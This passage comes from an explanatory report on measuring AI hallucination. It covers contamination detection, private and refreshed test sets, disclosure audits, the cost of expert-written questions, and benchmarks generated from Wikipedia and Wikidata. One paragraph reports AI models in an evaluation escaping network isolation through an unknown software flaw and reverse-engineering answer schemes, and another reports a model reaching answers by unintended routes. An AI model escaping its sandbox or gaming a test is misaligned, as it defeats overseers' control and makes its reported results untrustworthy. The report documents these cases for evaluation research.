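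The detectors did worst when the leak came in the last stage of training. Fine-tuning a finished 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on test questions raised its score from 48% to 60%, yet nearly all the detectors did little better than chance. The model had also become more confident about similar questions it had not seen, which left little difference in confidence for the detectors to find.

Leaks during reinforcement learning are also hard to detect. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that five existing detectors had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.59. Their method has a model answer a question, shows it that answer and asks for a different approach. If the model trained on the question, it tends to repeat the same reasoning, and its uncertainty rises and falls in the same places.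 The method had an AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another.

Even at 0.70, the method rates a leaked question as less suspicious than a clean one 30% of the time, so it can't establish whether a particular question leaked. But it works almost as well with only the three most likely tokens at each step, so outsiders could use it on some closed models. This kind of leak may also inflate scores less, since scores did not rise significantly when Wang and colleagues added test questions to a short run of reinforcement learning.

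Both teams used mathematics, science and logic problems, where models write long solutions. The answer to a hallucination item is often just a name or a number, which probably gives these methods too little text to work with.

### Comparing scores

Testers who can see only a model's answers can compare its accuracy on original and reworded questions, as in the MMLU experiment described earlier. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* that a fall in accuracy means little unless the tester knows how the model would have done without the leak. The comparison also fails if the model can apply a memorised answer to the reworded question, and their experiments, discussed below, suggest that models often can.

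Evaluators can also compare a model's accuracy on items from before and after its training cutoff. If accuracy drops sharply at the cutoff, the model may have memorised the older items. But developers report cutoffs themselves, and Angulo and colleagues point out that later training makes the date less clear. They also cite work in which reformatting the questions alone created or removed the drop.

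In a hallucination test, a drop in scores on newer questions can have a cause other than leakage. A model answering from memory can't know facts from after its training cutoff, so it will do worse on questions about them whether or not the older questions leaked. A fair comparison would need newly written questions about old facts, matched in difficulty to the earlier ones.

None of these methods can show that a test is clean. A method may find no leak only because it is too weak to detect one, and the next web crawl can pick up a test that is clean today.

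### Rewriting a leaked test

If a test has leaked, its owner could reword it automatically instead of replacing it. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of doing this. They checked that ten models showed no sign of having seen five tests, including TruthfulQA, and then deliberately leaked the tests to the models. They simulated mild leakage by training for one pass on a test mixed with 20,000 other examples, and heavy leakage by training for three passes on the test alone.

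A rewritten test should measure the same thing as the original, and a model that has seen the original should gain nothing from it. Let $R(M,D)$ be the list of right and wrong results of a clean model $M$ on a test $D$. Let $D^S$ be the rewritten test, $M^D$ the model after the leak, and $H$ the share of questions on which two lists differ. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = 1-H\big(R(M,D),\,R(M,D^S)\big),$$

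$$\text{resistance} = 1-H\big(R(M,D^S),\,R(M^D,D^S)\big).$$

The table gives some of the results for TruthfulQA, averaged over the ten models.

| Version of TruthfulQA | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, heavy leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Translated into French | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Six alterations combined | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

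Replacing words with synonyms or translating the questions made almost no difference to a test's resistance to leakage. Combining six alterations helped a little, but the leak still changed the results on 17% of the questions, compared with 21% for the unaltered test. The combined alterations also changed the results of models that had not been trained on the leaked test, on 28% of the questions. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning resisted leakage significantly better than the unaltered version on all five tests.

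The combined method also changed some questions so that their reference answers became wrong. For example, it expanded "At what age can you vote?" into a longer question about voting in the United States.

The other four methods had a language model write a new question related to the old one. On MMLU, their resistance after a mild leak was as high as 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the original, but their fidelity was at most 0.70. On a school science test, one of them turned a question about the products of a chemical reaction into a much harder one comparing several reactions.

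Fidelity requires the same result on each question, which is stricter than measuring a hallucination rate requires. A new set of equally hard questions could have low fidelity and still give the right rate. But someone has to show that the questions are equally hard, as Haimes and colleagues did for their replacement TruthfulQA questions.

### Keeping tests private, replacing items and cutting the network

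Prevention doesn't depend on spotting a leak afterwards, but each measure covers only some of the five routes.

| Measure | Item | Source document | Later outcome | Familiar pattern | During the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Regular new items | Closed until they leak | Closed only if the sources are new too | Closed if the answer was unsettled at the cutoff | Open if the template stays the same | Open |
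| No network access | Open | Open | Open | Open | Web search closed, other ways open |

A test's owner can keep the whole test private or publish the questions and withhold the answers. The owner can also encrypt the files, so that web crawlers collect only unreadable text as long as the key stays secret. Chen and colleagues also describe cryptographic systems in which the owner can test a model without either side revealing its data, so the owner would not have to send the questions to the model's developer. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted tests can enter training indirectly, for example when one model trains on another's output.

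Replacing items regularly limits how long a leaked question can distort the score. The replacement has to continue because people soon copy a new test to other sites and into other datasets. Some tests automate it. AntiLeakBench builds questions from knowledge newer than a model's cutoff. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes a test that generates fictional documents and questions from a new random seed each time. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates the items so that anyone can produce new ones.

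Cutting off the network stops models from searching the web during a test, but they may still find answers in other ways. In the cybersecurity evaluation of July 2026, OpenAI's models had no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in a store of software packages. Most of the models had also obtained the right answers without needing to escape, by working out the scheme that generated the answers. OpenAI says this scheme can be recovered from the test's published code.

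Some tests need the web, so testers can't block access to it and have to review what the model did instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives an example from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. An improved check found nine more cases in which the model had reached an answer in an unintended way. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

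### What publishers disclose

Readers can judge a score better if its publisher says which routes for leakage it closed. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders look for this information in 41 documents: 12 system cards (developers' reports on their own models), 20 papers introducing tests, and 9 reports from independent evaluators. The coders examined the first capability score in each document, so the audit measures typical practice, not the best. It left out three documents that both coders had excluded.

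| Route | Controls fully stated | At least mentioned | Coders agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Source document | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Later outcome | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Familiar pattern | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| During the test | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |

No document covered all five routes, and no system card mentioned any control against leaked items for the score examined. The two disclosure figures in the last row cover only the 21 documents in which the model could reach outside information. The agreement figures in every row come from the same 29 documents.

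Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. These values are low, especially compared with the kappa of 0.84 between the original codes and those of one coder who recoded five documents. But the two zeros are misleading because almost no documents mentioned source documents or familiar patterns. Two coders could have agreed most of the time by chance just by recording "absent".

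The finding that publishers almost never report controls on source documents therefore looks reliable. The 5% figure for leakage during the test is much less certain, because the coders often disagreed about whether that route applied. One of the paper's authors settled the disputed codes, and different decisions could have put the figure anywhere from 0% to 45%.

Angulo and colleagues propose accompanying each score with a short form that allows "unknown" as an answer for any route. Without that option, an evaluator who can't inspect a closed model's training data would have to guess or leave the entry blank.

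### The cost of secrecy

Private tests are becoming more common. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that tests with private questions or withheld answers now account for 60% of its overall ranking of models, the first time they have made up the majority.

Outsiders can't check test items that are kept private. Bang and colleagues could challenge TruthfulQA's answers about kindergarten and cannabis because the test is public. When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience, it revised questions it had found to be ambiguous or wrong, but it didn't state in its announcement how many there were. Outsiders can't count them or look for others among the private questions. Withholding only the answers causes a similar problem, because researchers have to send their results to a central grader and can't study the errors in detail.

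Artificial Analysis has also published a sample of AA-Omniscience questions, chosen so that accuracy and hallucination rates are consistent with those on the private set. Outsiders can check this sample for mistakes, though the private questions may contain more mistakes even if the scores match. The sample could also help detect leakage. If a future model hallucinates much less on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones.

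## Why expert-written tests are scarce

The owner of a test can replace leaked questions only if someone writes new ones, and a precise hallucination rate takes a lot of questions. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a model answers its staff's questions wrongly, and the true rate is 4%. If the test questions are a random sample of what the staff ask, estimating a rate $p$ to within a margin $E$ at 95% confidence takes about

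$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

questions. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. For $p=0.04$ and $E=0.01$, or one percentage point, $n$ is about 1,475. AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics, so the same precision in every topic would take about 62,000 questions, roughly ten times as many as it has.

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions, an average of 143 per topic. If a model's true rate of wrong answers on a topic is 4%, the margin of error with 143 questions is about 3 points, too wide to reliably tell a model that is wrong 2% of the time from one that is wrong 6% of the time. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions. The wrong-among-attempts rate also requires more, because it counts only questions the model tried to answer. If the model abstains on 30% of them, the hospital needs about 2,100 questions instead of 1,475.

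If an expert took an hour to write and check each question, 62,000 questions would take about 35 years of full-time work. At an assumed $100 an hour, they would cost $6.2 million, not including the cost of grading answers.

### What four tests took

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, is closest to this scale. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). It has 5,000 conversations, each with a rubric in which a physician lists what to look for in a reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports 48,000 grading points across the rubrics, or about 180 per physician.

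The HealthBench score gives credit for completeness, clear communication and following instructions as well as accuracy, so it is not a hallucination rate. The average score can also hide serious weaknesses. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models doubled their average score within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower and they remained unreliable in emergencies.

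In law, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three research tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). The tools search a legal database and have a language model answer from the results. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which makes two of them, had said this method reduced hallucinations in one of its tools to nearly zero. Magesh and colleagues took 20 questions from a bar exam course and 20 from an existing test, and wrote or adapted another 162. They pasted all 202 into each tool's web page by hand, ran them on GPT-4 for comparison, and scored the 808 answers themselves. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

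Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. But Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer or none to 62% of the questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. These figures imply that, among the remaining answers, the hallucination rate was about 45% for Ask Practical Law AI and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points on Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate of 17% and 6 or 7 points on the 33% rate of Westlaw's tool. That is precise enough to conclude that Westlaw's tool hallucinated more often. But only 22 of the questions contained a false premise, and on those alone the margin of error around a rate of 33% would be about 20 points.

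Chatbot answers about news and civic information also need expert judges. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* describes how 45 BBC journalists assessed four chatbots' answers to 100 current-affairs questions in December 2024. There were at most 400 answers, or about nine per journalist, but each had to be rated on seven criteria.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a longer project in 2026. The plan, described in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, is to ask leading models the same questions every day, judge the replies on five criteria, including factuality and consistency, and publish the results in full. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October and covers ten weeks and 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity's staff judged the answers by hand.

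Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and one model gave no coherent answer.

The table compares the four tests by the number of wrong answers they would yield if a model were wrong 4% of the time.

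| Test | Questions | Experts' work | Wrong answers expected at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 262 physicians helped write the conversations and rubrics | 200 |
| Magesh and colleagues | 202 | Legal researchers wrote or adapted 162 questions and judged every answer | 8 |
| BBC | 100 | 45 journalists judged the answers | 4 |
| Full Fact | 22 | Fact checkers and data scientists judged the answers | 1 |

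When only one wrong answer is expected, a model could easily get none or two, which would put its rate at 0% or 9%.

Full Fact partly makes up for this by repeating its questions. Asking 22 questions a day for ten weeks gives 1,540 answers per model, slightly more than the 1,475 in the hospital example. But a model that gets a question right on Monday will probably get it right on Tuesday, so repeats add less information than new questions would. A standard correction divides the number of answers by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers to each question and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 70 answers to each question and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,540 answers give about as much information as 43 independent ones. Repetition is much more useful for testing whether a model changes its answer from day to day.

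### Who can write and judge the questions

A question only has to be written once, but someone has to judge the answers again for every new model. Magesh and colleagues call studying legal tools this way expensive and time-consuming. An evaluator has to read the cited cases as well as the answer, and the answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words. Magesh and colleagues considered having the tools check their own answers but rejected this as unsuitable for law.

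Few teams can afford many expert judges. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 24 studies of chatbots that give health information to patients, found that 13 of the studies used panels of two to five experts. OpenAI avoided the recurring cost of expert grading by having GPT-4.1 grade the HealthBench answers against the physicians' rubrics.

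Cheaper workers often can't replace experts in writing reference answers, because they get too many of the questions wrong themselves. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, people with PhDs in the relevant field get 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field get 34%, even with web access.

Better models make suitable experts harder to find. In 2026 OpenAI released a successor test, HealthBench Professional, on which GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors who had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. If an ordinary doctor's answer is on average worse than the model's, it is a poor reference answer. The test's owner then has to pay more for a leading specialist or for several doctors who agree on the answer.

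### When experts disagree

Experts do not always agree, even with clear instructions. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person re-judge 48 of the answers using only the written criteria. This person chose the same label (correct, incomplete or hallucinated) for 41 of them, or 85%. The kappa was 0.77, which is good for such work and far better than the kappas in the audit of leakage disclosures. But disagreement on 15% of answers is large compared with a measured rate of 17%, and even larger compared with one of 4%.

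Some disagreements cancel out, but those caused by a consistently strict judge do not. Suppose a model is wrong 4% of the time. If the judge catches every real hallucination but also marks 2% of the correct answers as hallucinations, the measured rate will be about 6%. Adding questions narrows the margin of error around 6% but does not bring the estimate closer to 4%.

Expert-written tests are even harder to produce in law, because many legal questions have no single right answer. Judges develop the law case by case, so a new question may not have an answer yet. Test designers can leave such questions out, as AA-Omniscience does by requiring one short, exact answer to each question. Experts then agree more often, but the test no longer covers the questions lawyers are most likely to need help with.

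HealthBench raises a similar problem. The Decoder reports that its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the grader, but it doesn't show how much the doctors disagreed. A single expert can also be wrong. Having a second expert check every item might have caught some of TruthfulQA's mistaken reference answers, but it adds to the cost.

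### Confidential records and company documents

The most realistic questions come from real patients and clients, whose records are confidential. In *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information*, Sun, Yim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 papers on medical errors, misinformation and hallucination. They describe data privacy as a continuing obstacle and call for more datasets from real patient care.

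Real patient data was once very rare in tests of medical models. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a systematic review of 519 studies published up to February 2024, only 5% of which used real patient data. Almost all of the studies measured accuracy, but only 1.2% assessed calibration and uncertainty, which testers need to understand to judge whether a model abstains when it should. Another review found only one medication safety study that had tested a system in a real clinical setting.

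The share has risen since. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, and 1,048 of them, or 23%, used real patient data. The rest used simulated cases (1,857) or exam-style tasks (1,704). The share was similar in reviews of single specialties, at 24% of 187 studies in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* and 32% of 31 studies in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*.

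Part of the increase from 5% to 23% may come from different ways of counting, since Chen, Alyakin and colleagues used language models to help classify the studies. Tests that use real data can also be weak. Only 19 of the 1,048 studies were prospective randomised trials, and the infectious-disease review judged that 35% of its studies had too few cases.

None of these counts shows how much of the shortage is due to confidentiality. Exam questions are popular partly because they are easy to get and come with answers. But confidentiality limits reuse, because a hospital that tests a model on its own records usually can't publish them, so the next hospital has to build its own test.

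Doctors can instead invent cases, which avoids the privacy problem. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* points out that such cases are usually too few to cover the range of patients a real service sees. Researchers can also write anonymous descriptions of a random sample of real cases, but the sample will contain many similar common complaints and may miss a rare emergency, where a hallucination could do the most harm.

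Companies have the same problem with their own documents. A bank that wants to know how often a model misstates its lending rules needs questions that only people with access to those rules can write. A company that pays for such a test has little reason to give it away, and publishing it could reveal the documents. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, has a private test that Jackson and colleagues' company runs on many models. The test's 120 tasks cover 24 areas of legal practice, an average of five per area.

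### Languages

Writing a test in another language takes people who know both the language and the subject. Translating an existing test usually isn't enough, because medical guidelines, drug names and laws differ between countries. Even the same question in English may have a correct answer in London that is wrong in Lagos.

HealthBench is unusually broad, covering 49 languages and 26 specialties, but its 5,000 conversations average about 100 per language and fewer than four per combination of language and specialty. Reaching 1,475 conversations in every language would take about 72,000 in total.

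Most tests cover only one language. Of the 187 ophthalmology studies, 24 tested more than one language. AA-Omniscience is entirely in English, and many of its sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues warn that its results may not carry over to other languages or cultures.

### A short useful life

Experts may spend months on a test that stops being useful soon after it appears. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests that were meant to stay difficult for years but that models nearly mastered within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions vetted by experts, the leading models' scores rose 30 percentage points in a year.

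Scores on AA-Omniscience rose even faster, with the best Omniscience Index going from 4.8 when the test came out in November 2025 to 44 by September 2026. Since 90% of the questions were private, a good part of the increase probably reflects better models rather than leakage. Whatever the cause, the test's owner will need harder questions.

Reference answers also go out of date. In one hallucination that Magesh and colleagues found, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The same answer would count as correct on a test written before that ruling. Experts therefore have to recheck old questions as well as write new ones.

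Results also go out of date. Magesh and colleagues ran their questions between March and May 2024 and published their article about a year later, by which time the companies could have changed their tools. The questions have stayed useful for longer, and a newer test, HalluHard, reuses some of them.

Publishing the answers can make a test obsolete even sooner. In an earlier trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by chatbots in five months, including most models' claim that an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window was real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. This helps the public, but a question about the picture then measures whether a chatbot can find a fact check rather than how it handles an unchecked claim.

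Full Fact's new project faces the same difficulty. Its first report includes an appendix with the questions and model answers so that anyone can check them, but chatbots that search the web may also find them. Full Fact plans more reports over the coming year. If it reuses the same 22 questions, chatbots could do better simply because they have found the appendix.

### Why a general test can't fill the gap

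Jackson and colleagues found that buyers can choose the wrong model if they rely on general scores, as they might when their field has no test of its own. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest Omniscience Index overall and led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. But GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that chose by the overall ranking would have passed over the model with the best health score. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

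Some of these differences may be due to chance. The six domains average 1,000 questions each, so a model with Claude 4.1 Opus's overall results would have a margin of error of about 5 points on the index in a typical domain, roughly as large as its overall score of 4.8. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because they all answered the same questions, but a narrow lead in one domain still means little. Newer models have also overtaken all three leaders since then. The results are better evidence that an overall ranking can mislead than that a hospital should use any particular model.

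Even a single domain can be too broad. The legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested hallucinated slightly more often on questions about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, the questions closest to lawyers' everyday work. They were most accurate on questions with a false premise, such as whether a pedestrian can be charged with theft for blocking sunlight from a solar panel. A legal test made up mostly of false-premise questions would therefore have made these tools look better than they are in practice.

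Jackson and colleagues have published 600 questions that a law firm could use to check a new model, but they advise against using this sample for results on a single domain. It averages only 100 questions per domain, which widens the margin of error on a domain's index score to about 16 points.

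## Generating questions from documents and databases

A hospital that can't pay doctors to write 1,475 questions can have a language model write them from documents the hospital already trusts. The generator (the model or program that writes the questions) doesn't need medical knowledge, because it only turns statements in a document into questions, and the same document supplies the reference answers.

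### From a Wikipedia page to a score

PreciseWikiQA is the part of HalluLens that contains 5,000 short questions about Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues begin with GoodWiki, a collection of 44,754 Wikipedia pages that carry a good-quality mark. If they simply drew pages at random, one run could include more famous subjects than the next, and a model's score would move even though the model had not changed. They therefore sort the pages into ten bands by harmonic centrality, which measures how easy a page is to reach through links. For a page $x$ it is

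$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)},$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links a reader has to click to get from page $y$ to page $x$. A page one click away adds 1 to the total, and a page ten clicks away adds 0.1. The total is a rough guide to how often a subject comes up in training data, so band 0 holds the most obscure pages and band 9 the best known. Bang and colleagues draw 500 pages from each band and pick one section of each page at random.

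The generator reads the section and writes a question about it. The question has to make sense to someone who has never seen the page, which can make it long. One question was what rank *Honeyland* received as the best foreign film of 2019 in an IndieWire survey of over 300 critics. Without the year and the survey, the question would have no definite answer.

In a separate step, the generator answers the question using only the section. If the section doesn't contain the answer, the generator has to write a new question. Bang and colleagues also discard any question whose answer is longer than ten words, so that a grader can easily compare answers.

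The tested models then answer from memory, and Llama 3.1 70B grades their replies. It first decides whether a model abstained. If not, it compares the reply with the reference answer and marks the reply correct, incorrect or unverifiable. A model that disputes the question instead of answering it gets no credit for abstaining, because the question is supposed to be sound.

All of this happens again for the next evaluation, with new pages and new questions. That could make scores jump around, but across three runs the standard deviation averaged less than 1.01%. Chance alone would produce most of that. A model that attempts 4,800 questions and gets 45% of them wrong has a standard deviation of

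$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times 0.55}{4800}}\approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points},$$

even if every set of questions is equally hard. Drawing new questions therefore seems to add very little variation of its own. The figure is less reassuring for models that abstain a lot. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the questions, which left about 850 attempts and a standard deviation of about 1.7 points from chance.

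If a question generator makes the same kind of mistake in every run, the scores will be stable but wrong.

Newer models were not always more reliable. Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same number of parameters as the older Llama 3.1 70B, declined 20% of the questions, compared with 52% for the older model. It answered 40% of the questions correctly, up from 30%, but it also answered about 40% incorrectly, up from about 18%. On the Omniscience Index, the older model would have scored 12 and the newer one about 0.

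The difficulty bands also show where a model abstains, which a single average would hide. Llama 3.1 405B declined to answer more often on obscure pages, and its rate of wrong answers among the questions it attempted stayed fairly constant across the bands.

LongWiki applies the same method to answers of a paragraph or more. The generator writes 250 prompts, including one about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. All 250 come from the five better-known bands, since models would decline too many prompts about obscure subjects. A model then splits each reply into claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia. The passages supported 71% of GPT-4o's claims and 38% of Mistral Nemo's. Some of the remaining claims may be true, because a fact missing from the selected passages counts as unsupported. A model could get a high percentage by making one safe claim and stopping, so Bang and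 colleagues also measure how many supported claims it makes, up to a target of 32.

### Facts that changed after the cutoff

PreciseWikiQA measures recall, so its facts have to be old enough for the models to have trained on them. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiLeakBench*, instead want facts too new for the models to have trained on. They criticise tests that collect newly published questions without checking whether the knowledge in them is new, since an exam question written this year may depend on facts published decades ago.

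One method of generating questions takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database maintained by volunteers. Wikidata stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, often with the dates when the fact began and stopped being true. For example, one entry lists Lionel Messi as a member of the football team Paris Saint-Germain from August 2021 to June 2023, and the next lists him as joining Inter Miami in July 2023. A program sorts these entries by date and looks for an object that changed after a model's training cutoff. It skips cases where the object changed back, such as when a player returned to his old club.

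The program then searches the history of the relevant Wikipedia article for a version written after the change, and it keeps the article only if the summary mentions both Messi and Inter Miami. A template supplies the question, "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?", so neither a language model nor a person has to write anything.

AntiLeakBench gives the tested model the article along with the question, so it measures whether the model can read a document correctly, not what it remembers. Under the definitions in HalluLens, a model that answers "Paris Saint-Germain" despite being given the new article produces an intrinsic hallucination. A hospital would face the same problem if it gave a model this year's drug guideline and the model answered from last year's.

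Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on facts from before and after each model's cutoff. Scores generally fell after the cutoff. Vicuna 7B's scores began to decline around its cutoff in September 2022, while GPT-4o mini's stayed level until October 2023 and then declined. In the multiple-choice version, one option is the answer that used to be true. The table shows how Mistral Nemo's choices changed between older and newer facts.

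| Mistral Nemo's choice | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 91.0% | 85.5% |
| Outdated answer | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| "Unknown" or an unrelated answer | 2.6% | 1.2% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the scores on older facts. That is probably part of the explanation, but the table suggests that the model's memory also lowered the scores on newer facts. Memory helps when the document states an older fact, because the two agree. When the document states a newer fact, they conflict, and the model becomes more likely to give the outdated answer. All the correct answers that Mistral Nemo lost seem to have been replaced by outdated ones. The 5.5-point drop therefore includes errors caused by this conflict, and probably overstates how much contamination had raised the scores. Questions with no earlier answer, such as who heads a newly founded company,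 would avoid the conflict.

Some models' performance also began to decline before their training cutoffs. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because training data contains less about recent events, which people take time to write about.

The main scores come from a version in which models write their own answers and a program checks for an exact match. Exact matching is too strict for these scores to serve as hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 8B matched exactly on only 19% of the basic questions but scored 66% on a measure that gives credit for shared words, so many of its failures were probably due to format. The scores are more useful for comparing conditions. When Wu and colleagues added seven irrelevant documents, Gemma 2 9B fell from 85% to 55%, while GPT-4o rose from 81% to 85%. They also asked questions that chain facts together, such as who coaches the team that Messi plays for, and GPT-4o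 scored 72% on those.

To test a newer model, a tester downloads the latest copy of Wikidata and runs the program again. This takes little work, but if the model is released soon after its training cutoff, the tester has only a short period from which to collect changed facts. Clubs and governments also often announce a change before it takes effect, so a model may have trained on the announcement even when the start date falls after its cutoff. The method works only for facts that a database stores with dates, such as a politician's office or a player's team. These rarely include the right dose of a drug for a patient with kidney disease.

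### Three facts about a random subject

A database that links subjects in this way is called a knowledge graph. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test what models remember, including about subjects few people would think to ask about. Its program draws a random sample of people, businesses, paintings and other things, giving priority to the less common types. It then picks three random facts about one of them, leaving out trivial ones such as a person's given name. If the graph has fewer than three suitable facts about a subject, the program moves on to another.

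Every question follows the same template. One asks for an overview of Robin Williams in about 200 words, including his occupation, place of birth and children. It also gives the years of his birth and death to help the model identify the right Robin Williams.

The grading has two stages. The first compares the reply with the Wikipedia description of the subject. A reply about something else gets no points, and Robertson and colleagues count it as a failure of breadth. If the reply describes the right subject, the second stage checks the three facts and gives a point for each correct one. Mistakes here count as failures of depth. Describing the wrong actor is a different problem from giving the wrong birthplace for the right actor, but most hallucination rates combine the two. The depth rate measures incomplete answers as well as false ones, because an omitted fact also gets no point.

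KGHaluBench gives a model one point out of three for abstaining. A model that describes the right subject and has a chance $q$ of getting each fact right can expect $3q$ points from answering, so it should answer whenever $q$ is above one third. The Omniscience Index rewards an answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, so KGHaluBench rewards guessing at lower confidence.

Random draws raise the same problem here as in PreciseWikiQA, since one set of questions may be harder than another. Bang and colleagues balance the difficulty in advance with their ten bands, whereas Robertson and colleagues correct for it afterwards. They estimate how popular a subject is from seven statistics, including its page views and the number of links to it, and how complex the three requested facts are. The difficulty of a question is then

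$$Q_d=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(Q_{\text{avg}}-EP)}},$$

where $Q_{\text{avg}}$ is the average complexity of the three facts, $EP$ is the subject's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose $\alpha$ is 4. A question with a complexity of 0.8 about a subject with a popularity of 0.3 gets a difficulty of 0.88. If the two values are the other way round, it gets 0.12. Robertson and colleagues use these values to adjust a model's accuracy.

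The correction depends on how well earlier models did, because Robertson and colleagues set the weights for different kinds of subject and fact from average scores on past questions. If later models learn a lot more about paintings but little more about businesses, their correct answers about paintings will count for too much under the old weights. The bands in PreciseWikiQA don't depend on any model's answers, but they measure only how well connected a page is, and a well-connected page can still contain an obscure fact.

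### Experts as reviewers

Wikipedia and Wikidata contain little of what a lawyer or a doctor needs to know, and nobody with professional knowledge checks each question generated from them. HalluHard, the newer test that reuses some of the legal questions by Magesh and colleagues, compromises by having language models write most of its opening questions and experts review them. The questions cover law, medicine, research and coding.

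Reviewing questions costs less than writing them, but how much less depends on how carefully the experts review. At ten minutes per question instead of an hour, the 62,000 questions in the earlier estimate would take about 6 years instead of 35 and cost about $1 million. In ten minutes, an expert might catch a badly worded question but miss a reference answer that depends on an overruled case.

HalluHard also adds follow-up questions, which the other tests don't have. People who ask a chatbot about a court ruling often go on to ask what it means for their own case. If the model made up the ruling in its first answer, its later answers may build on the invention. Even without that effect, a longer conversation is more likely to contain an error. A model with a 10% chance of a hallucination in each reply has a 27% chance of at least one in three replies, if the errors are independent. A test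 with single questions would give a rate of 10%, which understates the risk for someone who relies on the whole conversation.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is the largest attempt to generate questions on professional subjects from documents instead of having experts write them. Jackson and colleagues chose six domains that together accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024 and in which people increasingly use language models. They divided these into 42 topics and collected official documentation and other well-recognised sources, using the latest versions where possible.

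GPT-5 then wrote, filtered and revised the questions, and people only reviewed and validated them. Each question had to have one short, exact answer, include all the context needed to find it, and test knowledge of the subject rather than of a particular document. Law was a partial exception to the last requirement, because lawyers need to know what a given section of a statute says.

The revision step shows what tends to go wrong when a model writes questions from a text. The table gives four examples.

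| First version | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law? | Many cases fit | Now specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020 |
| What error is thrown in the example of super.prop? | Refers to an example the reader can't see | Now asks which JavaScript error comes from using the delete operator on super.prop |
| How much would the Bingham Canyon mine produce a year at full capacity, at a copper price of 70 cents a pound? | Ambiguous | Removed |
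| On what date was the Python 3.13 documentation last modified? | Tests knowledge of the document, not of Python | Removed |

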